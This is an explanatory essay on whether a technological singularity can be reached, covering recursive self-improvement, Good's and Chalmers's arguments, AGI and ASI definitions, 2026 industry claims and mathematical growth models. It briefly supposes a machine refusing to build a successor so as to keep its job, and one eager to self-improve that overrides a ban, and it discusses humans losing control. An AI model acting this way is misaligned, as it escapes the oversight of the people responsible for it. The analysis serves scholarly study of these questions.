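# Can a Technological Singularity Be Reached? The Question for AGI, Superintelligence and Manufacturing

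## What the question asks, and where AGI and ASI come in

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress, driven by machines that improve machines, goes beyond what humans can predict or control. The mechanism most writers propose is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which helps build still better AI. If this loop made capability rise fast, and ever faster, the result would be an intelligence explosion. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe a causal sequence in which RSI is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process, and the singularity is the end state. Engineers have since asked whether factories could go through something similar.

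Whether a technological singularity can be reached depends a good deal on what the term means, and that meaning has changed several times since the 1950s.

### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the word in this connection is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of modern computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled that the two of them had once talked about how technology kept advancing faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not make clear which of them chose the word, and his one-sentence account of the conversation does not mention intelligent machines.

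The idea that machines would surpass people came from other sources. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a line that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early ideas. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave a reason to expect runaway improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and reasoned that it could design even better machines. He coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the result, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

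Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the word and the mechanism together, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in a paper for a NASA symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that at the singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of riches. The paper lists four routes to such intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

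The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the term in his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), Kurzweil also meant the moment when AI exceeds humanity's collective intelligence, but added that people would merge with their computers through nanotechnology and brain implants. He extrapolated from long-run trends in technology and predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045.

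### Three senses of "singularity"

By 2007 people were mixing these ideas together, which annoyed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he separated three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). Their modest claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, Moore's law is the trend of regular doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. Anyone who extends it to the year 2099 assumes, contrary to Good, that smarter-than-human designers would not speed the trend up. They also assume, contrary to Vinge, that people today can foresee what such designers would do.

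Dividing ideas of the singularity by outcome is more useful than dividing them by school when the question is whether a singularity is possible. The strictest outcome is infinite growth in finite time, called singular growth from here on, in which a quantity would pass every finite level before some finite date. This is close to what mathematicians mean by a singularity, a point where a quantity ceases to have a finite value. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives an example from Yudkowsky's early writing. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and AI running on those computers does the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four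 years. Chalmers adds that physics will not allow the series to go on for ever. A finite supply of energy would be enough to stop it.

In a weaker sense, a singularity is a very rapid rise in capability that stops at a finite level. Chalmers calls an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism the core sense of the word, whether or not anything goes to infinity, because speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range in a short time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that, strictly, only growth that heads for infinity at a finite date has a singularity, but that people commonly use the word for any rapid take-off. This weaker sense is vague because "very rapid" is a matter of degree, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a singularity happened.

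The remaining sense is the failure of human prediction or control, which depends on people as much as on machines. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a weak player could still confidently predict who would win, so superhuman intelligence alone would not make the future wholly unpredictable. Control is separate from prediction, since a person can switch off a chess computer without foreseeing any of its moves. Either could fail without explosive growth, if progress were steady but institutions adapted even more slowly.

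An argument against one of these outcomes may therefore not rule out the others. Finite energy rules out the infinite series, but it does not settle whether AI could become a thousand times more capable in a year, or whether people could stay in charge if it did.

### The claims of 2026

Several prominent technologists announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, an article from August, describes their positions, none of which depends on infinite growth. Elon Musk had been making the claim since January. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded and placed humanity in the singularity's "foothills". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", which is more careful in one respect,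 because a quantity that grows exponentially is finite on every date.

Axios described the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This definition is easy to meet, since a self-improvement loop can start and then fade. The same article reported that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, and that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

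Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most explicit definition in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Clark described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and said that convincing evidence of its start had appeared that year. The evidence Clark cited included AI's part in solving long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Clark also said that Anthropic's researchers now produced almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This evidence of acceleration bears on the second sense, but it does not show how long the acceleration will last. Clark quoted Vinge too, but Clark's definition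 omits the condition that opens Vinge's sentence, that "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress".

Other claims rest on evidence less directly tied to the loop in which machines improve other machines. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn reports that since then, incorporations through one of Stripe's services had more than doubled, and new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year. Those figures fit a boom in small businesses that use AI tools, which could happen without any machine improving another.

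Altman's own usage supports them. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". A threshold already passed in July cannot still be ahead in December unless the word has changed its meaning, and Sanders notes that there is no agreed, measurable threshold to check it against. In the same conversation, Altman wanted governments to limit how far AI may outgrow human intelligence, so that people could still understand and predict the future. This is the singularity in the third sense, treated as a danger that policy could still avert.

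### Narrow AI, AGI, ASI and the theoretical ceiling

Claims about the singularity also differ in the kind of AI they assume. Narrow AI performs well, sometimes better than people, but only in one limited domain. The usual examples are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people in virtually every domain.

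These definitions don't specify which people to compare AI with or what counts as "far". Genewein and colleagues specify both. They define AGI as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already outperform people in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start.

An ASI would reliably outperform a very large group of human experts on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The group would consist of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a big corporation, working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning available in 2010. The 2010 limit is needed because people with unlimited tools could match any ASI by first building one of their own and giving it the problem. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are not ASIs because each excels in only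 one domain. A system that equalled human experts in every domain without surpassing them would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI. An ASI need not be a single mind and might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

Other writers use different thresholds. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass any individual human, which is more than AGI requires but less than ASI requires. Chalmers's superintelligence has to exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, a gap that is hard to measure.

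Universal AI is a theoretical limit above all of these. It rests on a measure published in 2007 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. The measure is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, meaning roughly every task that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical construction of Hutter's, though other agents may do better in particular environments. AIXI starts from every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability. It updates those probabilities as observations come in and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward.

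AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it exactly, however much time and memory it has. Real programs can only approximate it from below. The construction provides a scale on which human intelligence is one position among many, and much higher positions are mathematically possible. It does not show how high on that scale a physical machine could get. Genewein and colleagues also concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of what is useful in this one.

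### How the question changes with the machine

For AGI, the question is whether anyone can build it and whether it would be enough to start the loop. The median person cannot do AI research, so a machine at exactly that level might contribute nothing to the design of its successor. Good's reasoning would not apply to such a machine, because it begins with one that is better than anyone at designing machines. However, developers could run many copies of an AGI at high speed, and the copies could pool what they learned, which no group of median people can do. An AGI that is superhuman in some respects may also turn out to be superhuman at research.

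AGI may also be unnecessary. A system that was bad at most of what people do but excellent at programming and running experiments could in principle drive the loop by itself. How much AI research a system can do is therefore better evidence about a singularity than whether it counts as AGI.

For ASI, the open questions are whether intelligence can go far above human level and whether the loop would get it there. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count, and they expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing to determine where it stops. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. Only the last of these is the loop, so showing that ASI is possible does not show that an intelligence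 explosion is. ASI could arrive after decades of steady engineering without an explosion, and a loop could speed AI up for a few years and then die out well short of ASI.

### Possible, feasible, and likely by a date

Each of these questions has three versions, in increasing order of strength. An outcome is possible in principle if it is consistent with logic and physics. It is feasible in practice if people or their machines could bring it about with resources they could realistically gather. Whether it is likely by a given date depends on both of these and on what people choose to do.

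The approximations of AIXI show how possibility and feasibility can differ. Researchers have formulated algorithms that are guaranteed to approach the universal limit as they get more computing power and running time. This is an argument about possibility, since it shows that more computation keeps helping in principle. It doesn't imply a date, and it doesn't support feasibility either, because the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal step in intelligence.

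Missed forecasts, by contrast, are a reason to distrust the next predicted date but very weak evidence that a singularity cannot happen. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good had predicted, and Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped.

Chalmers separates whether a singularity is possible from whether and when it will happen. *The Singularity* argues that superintelligence will arrive within centuries "absent defeaters", a condition that covers disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers, writing in 2010, would still have been surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades. A limit of the kind Altman proposes would be a defeater, since it might prevent a singularity from ever occurring without making it any less possible. Vinge, by contrast, held that if the singularity can happen, it will,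 because the advantages of automation are so great that a ban would only let someone else get there first. This claim about competition between companies and states needs its own evidence.

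## The case that a singularity can be reached

Most people who argue that a singularity is possible mean an intelligence explosion, not infinite growth. Nearly all their arguments come from one paragraph of Good's 1965 paper. According to Muehlhauser, Good had already described the idea in 1959.

### Good's argument and its missing step

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
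2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. Each gain in a machine's ability brings a comparable gain in its ability to design machines.
5. A series of ever better machines would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

Good never states step 4, but his conclusion depends on it. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are. It can then design a machine better than itself, and by the same reasoning so can its successor. Ability would keep rising, but the total gain could still be small. If the first successor is 10% more able than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, infinitely many generations add only about 21%.

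Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he spent little time on objections. One came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would buy ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that even such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

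Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often quote the line without this condition. The condition leaves open whether people would stay in charge, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works equally well if they do not.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

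Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 as a series of steps so that opponents could see which one they had to deny. He distinguishes three levels: AI is at least as intelligent as the average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries and lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Any of these steps could be blocked by a defeater, which is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

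Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it faster. The philosopher John Searle has objected that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, which is reasonable here because a machine can design a better machine whether or not it is conscious. This part of the case needed more defence in 2010 than it does now that AI systems outperform people at many tasks.

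The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because a more accurate emulation is only a more accurate copy. Machine learning does look extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. It also produced today's leading systems, so Chalmers's premise has held up well so far. Someone could still deny the premise by claiming that human intelligence is the highest possible, or that people's capacity to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly their own level. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible.

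### The proportionality thesis

For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers repeats Good's argument and states its missing premise. He calls this premise the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In 2012, replying to 26 commentaries on his paper, he still called the thesis "the key issue".

His formal version is short. Let G(x) be the ability of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest ability of any system that x could create. The thesis is that whenever a is more able than b,

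G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people can build a machine δ times as able as themselves, where δ is greater than 1. By the thesis, the best machine it can build is at least δ times as able as the best machine people can build. The second machine can therefore be at least δ² times as able as people, the third δ³ times, and the nth δⁿ times. A hundredfold gain takes 49 generations if each is 10% better than the last, or seven if each is twice as good.

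Because a finite number of rounds is enough, Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system and for no more than, say, 100 rounds. This answers the objection that nothing can grow forever, but not the objection that returns fall from the start, as in the series of gains that stops at 21%.

Chalmers offers less evidence that returns would hold up. He points out that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average human could design nothing important. This illustrates how a small advantage can decide whether someone solves a problem at all. But the thesis also requires the advantage to keep producing gains as the problems get harder, and a single comparison between two people cannot show that.

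Whether the thesis holds also depends on how intelligence is measured. Suppose four successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, each double the one before. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so each gain is proportionally smaller than the last. The thesis holds only on the first scale, although the machines are the same. Chalmers responds that the scale has to fit people's intuitive sense of what counts as far more intelligent, which rules out some scales but does not determine which one to use.

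He then shows that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence. It requires only a self-amplifying capacity (his example is programming skill) and a link between that capacity and something people care about, such as the ability to do science. A capacity is self-amplifying if increasing it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. This version fits present-day AI better because it allows for a machine that is brilliant at programming and mediocre at much else.

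### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers sorts the ways in which an explosion might fail to happen into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

A structural obstacle would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself enough. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers regards shrinking gains as perhaps the most serious of these obstacles, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since made them central to his case against the singularity hypothesis. Chalmers thinks improvement by small steps is unlikely to get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse, because a design can be changed in an enormous number of ways and a designer can jump to a very different design.

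A correlation obstacle arises when one ability grows explosively but few others improve with it. Programming ability might grow rapidly while the ability to solve social problems or make peace stays the same. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly such abilities are correlated, although he suspects that enough of them are. A machine could also be poor at some task and still be good at building other machines that excel at it.

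Defeaters are manifestation obstacles, meaning that the capacity for an explosion exists but nobody uses it. Situational defeaters include wars, other disasters and shortages of resources; Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature peter out for lack of something such as energy. Motivational defeaters include a ban, a general loss of interest, or advanced AI systems that prefer not to create successors. He considers motivational defeaters the likeliest reason for an explosion not to happen. One machine that badly wanted to build better machines could overcome them, but probably only if it came first, since other advanced machines might otherwise hold it back. When Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try one, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

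For the question of possibility, structural obstacles matter most, since a real one could rule out an explosion whatever people decide to do.

### Bostrom's ratio

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the question as one of effort against resistance. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R.

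Here I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into raising it, and R is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply the effort. At a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system begins to supply most of it. From then on, a rise in I also raises O, and growth in I speeds up unless R rises as well.

*Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), an online reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book, summarizes his reasons for thinking that R might be low for AI. AI might lack only one last insight. A human-level machine could quickly read the whole internet, or its owners could buy it more hardware. Bostrom contrasts this with organizations in general, where enormous effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. He concludes that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though it could take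 decades or longer.

Grace points out that the equation is true by definition, so the evidence has to come from estimates of O and R. One of the ten steps in Grace's outline of the argument was that recalcitrance would not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, which plays the same role as the proportionality thesis. Grace doubted that the argument works, and gave an example of how weak self-improvement can be before crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, which barely speeds up its next improvement.

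Events have also weakened one of Bostrom's reasons, that a human-level machine could gain a lot by reading the internet. A participant in the reading group asked why such a machine would not already have read most of it on the way to human level. Developers did train their models on huge amounts of online text long before anyone agreed that the models had reached AGI. Models have already made that large gain, so it is no longer available to the first AGI.

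In one worked example, Bostrom holds R constant, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He did not offer the equation as a forecast. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of the book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that he called his equations "intended for illustration only" and warned that R would not stay constant near the physical limits of information processing, and might not even before then.

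### Yudkowsky and the nuclear pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) frames the same question in terms of investment. An AI can use its mental work to acquire more computing power or better algorithms, which let it do more mental work. He asks how large the return is on each such investment.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without that delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. So the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from each round. An AI that can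 improve itself by rewriting its software would go through its rounds much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky describes what might happen with returns of different sizes. If k is well below 1, each improvement makes the next so much harder that progress soon fizzles out, and even millions of copies of von Neumann would achieve little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, perhaps until its doubling time is between a month and a year. If k is far above 1, and the system doesn't have to wait for new factories, one AI could race ahead of everyone else.

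The evidence he collects is mixed. In chess, multiplying a program's computing power by a fixed factor adds only a fixed number of points to its rating, which seems to suggest that growth in intelligence would fizzle out. Better algorithms helped much more. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. These improvements show that there was room for better software, but human programmers made them, so they don't show that chess programs could have done so.

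Yudkowsky expects high returns, partly because of human evolution. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*, which suggests that each advance in intelligence was not far harder than the last. He admits that this version of the argument is "incredibly oversimplified". It is also evidence about natural selection, which did not become more intelligent as brains improved.

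His other main argument is that every advance in recorded history came from brains of essentially the same design. The inventors of farming, science and computers could not use their gains to give themselves bigger or faster brains, but an AI could do something like that. If Yudkowsky is right, the steady pace of past growth does not prove that AI would also grow steadily. History also contains no example of the process he predicts. He concludes that no single law covers all the historical cases and leaves the size of the return as an open problem.

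### Reasons to expect room above human level

However good the returns, an explosion needs somewhere to go. Chalmers's reason for expecting room is that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues have more specific reasons, which come from the differences between digital computers and brains:

- **Copying.** Developers can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and can start, pause or restore copies as they need them.
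- **Speed.** More computing power lets an AI think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. It can also take in several books in seconds.
- **Memory.** An AI's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems can already memorize large parts of the internet.
- **Shared experience.** What one copy learns can go directly to the others, whereas people have to compress what they know into speech or writing.
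- **Changing hardware.** An AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly even while it is running.

These advantages grow as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if only one copy of an AGI were affordable at first, enormous numbers of copies could run later.

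Brains may keep some advantages. Computing with continuous signals, as the brain does, could in principle use less energy than computing with digits. Genewein and colleagues also report a suggestion by N. Lawrence that people form deep, abstract ideas because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine without that restriction might never need such ideas or learn to form them. AI systems seem to pick up some human abstractions from training on human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

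Most of the advantages on the list let AI systems do more work without making any single system better at thinking, and Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. But there is very probably room above human level for ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because fast copies that cooperate well may be enough to meet their definition. It is harder to say whether a single mind could be far more intelligent than any human, and the ease of copying AI systems does little to settle that question.

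### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Recursive improvement is one of four routes to ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe, and developers could follow several at once.

The most direct route is to scale up computing power, models and data. Searching through more possibilities is rarely enough outside toy problems, so developers also have to make the search more efficient. High-quality human text may run out later this decade, and more training data would then have to come from simulations or AI systems. Still, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to ASI. They see the main uncertainty as whether investment, energy and chip production can grow for long enough.

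A second possible route to ASI is a new kind of algorithm. Today's models mostly stop learning once their training ends, and many researchers are looking for ways to let them continue. A more radical change might be a new architecture or a completely different type of hardware. Such breakthroughs are almost impossible to forecast, so this route gives a reason to think ASI is possible but very little idea of when it might arrive.

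ASI could also emerge from many AGIs working together, for example in a fully automated company. Human organizations need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a limited number of others. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. So far, groups of AI systems have gained mostly from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues do not know whether copies of the same model would benefit from specializing as people do.

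The most familiar form of recursive improvement is AI that writes better code or designs better chips. AI can also improve by generating its own training data. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, although its underlying design stayed the same. A group of AI systems could also divide up its work more efficiently and use the resources saved to add more members, which would allow further specialization. According to Genewein and colleagues, the result could be explosive growth, an early halt or anything in between, and there is no earlier case on which to base a forecast.

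### What depends on proportionality

Some of the case is true by definition. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than people at designing machines, and Bostrom's equation is also true by definition. Other premises are empirical but have solid support, such as the claim that developers can extend the methods behind current AI. The proportionality thesis is also empirical, but nobody has tested it over many rounds, because no AI has yet designed a long series of successors by itself.

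If the thesis holds for only a few rounds before returns collapse, this mechanism cannot produce infinite growth. An intelligence explosion might still happen, depending on how much each round adds. Ten rounds of 10% would make a system about 2.6 times as capable, which few people would call an explosion. Five doublings would make it 32 times as capable, and many people would call that an explosion if it happened within a year or two. Chalmers adds that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have at least some of an explosion's effects.

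ASI would also remain possible by the other three routes. The loss of human control that some people mean by "singularity" does not require many rounds either. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, they write, while the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much of this work as people do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's pace.

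To show what this might mean for human institutions, they imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Their forecast assumes that AI's total output keeps growing quickly after it matches that of human researchers. More chips and cheaper computing could sustain that growth for a while even if AI systems turned out to be poor at designing their successors.

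## When self-improvement would produce a singularity, and when only rapid growth

Chalmers's argument counts generations of machines but gives no dates for them, so a hundredfold gain in 49 generations could take a week or a thousand years. Singular growth is defined by a date, so testing for it requires a model that includes time. Most such models are equations that relate how fast capability grows to its current level.

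### The growth exponent

The simplest equation of this kind is

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a positive constant that sets the overall pace. The power p is the growth exponent. Doubling A makes it grow four times as fast if p is 2, but only about 1.4 times as fast if p is ½.

When p is 0, capability rises in a straight line. Between 0 and 1 it rises faster, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At exactly 1 all doublings take equally long, which is exponential growth. Above 1 each doubling takes a constant fraction, 2^(1−p), of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

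The date of the singularity takes a few lines to work out. Dividing the equation by A^p and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives, for p above 1,

A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p) = k(p − 1)t.

Since 1 − p is negative, A^(1−p) shrinks to zero as A grows. Capability therefore passes every finite level before the date

t∗ = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1)).

With p = 2, k = 1 and A₀ = 1, the solution is the hyperbola A = 1/(1 − t), and the blow-up date t∗ is 1. If t is in years, A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after nine-tenths of the year, and 1,000 with less than nine hours left. Exponential growth with the same k and starting value reaches only 2.7 by the end of the year.

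In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents just above 1. The singularity comes later as the exponent falls, but it disappears only when the exponent reaches 1. With k and A₀ both equal to 1, an exponent of 1.01 gives a singularity at t = 100.

That date has little practical meaning, though. By t = 50 capability would already have risen by a factor of about 10³⁰, and any real process would probably have run into some limit long before. With an exponent of 0.99 there is no singularity, yet capability still rises by a factor of about 10¹⁷ by t = 50. So although the threshold at 1 is mathematically sharp, we can infer rather little from it alone about how much growth to expect over a given period.

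### Where the exponent comes from in AI research

Several recent models derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains the equation's parts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents the "stepping-on-toes effect": people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is ½, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. β, which is above zero, represents the "fishing-out effect", in which people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work.

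With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown.

AI could remove the dependence on population. Let A now be the computational efficiency of AI, and let C be the computing power that a company devotes to AI research. If AI does all the research, then

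L = CA,

because an AI that needs half as much computing can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and plays the part of k. The growth exponent is then

p = 1 + λ − β.

The extra AI researchers add λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of research subtracts β from it. Growth produces a singularity if λ is larger than β.

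People who try to measure these effects usually report a different number, the returns to research effort, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's model, r = λ/β. Dividing the original equation by A gives A's percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). Each doubling of L multiplies this rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of A divides it by 2^β, so the rate holds steady if A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. In such steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as L does, so A also doubles λ/β times for every doubling of cumulative effort.

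Since β is positive, λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is above β. So r exceeds 1 exactly when p does. The two are not the same number, however. The link between them is

p = 1 + β(r − 1).

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r = 1.5 and p = 1.2. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.5 but lowers p to 1.1, which doubles the time to the singularity if k and A₀ are both 1.

The growth exponent p and the return to research effort are easy to mix up because writers use the letter r for both. Ord's r is the exponent p. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, r is the return to research effort. The report gives a toy example for each side of the threshold. If the first doubling takes two months, the next 1.5 months, and each one after that three-quarters as long as the last, infinitely many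 doublings fit into eight months. If the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, the growth rate keeps falling. The exponent p is about 1.4 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in the intelligence of any AI. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would if that brought greater gains. But a model of a true intelligence explosion would still need some way to measure a system's intelligence.

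### Early models by Solomonoff and Moravec

Computer scientists wrote equations like these long before economists turned to AI. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) imagined machines that could do the work of computer scientists and asked what would happen if somebody kept spending money on them. He let c be the size of the computer science community, including AI, with the human community counting as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys.

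In the model, spending at a rate R adds to the community at a speed of Rx. The community in turn makes computing cheaper, so that x grows at a percentage rate proportional to c. Solomonoff set that rate so that people alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the trend at the time. Once there was as much AI labour as human labour, the cost would halve every two years. Writing h for (ln 2)/4, he combined the two relations into one:

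dc/dt = h(c² − 1)/2 + R.

When c is large, the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent is effectively 2, and the community becomes infinite in finite time for any positive R. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the initial prices would buy as much AI as the whole human community, this takes about four and a half years. At a hundredth of that spending, it takes a little over 21 years.

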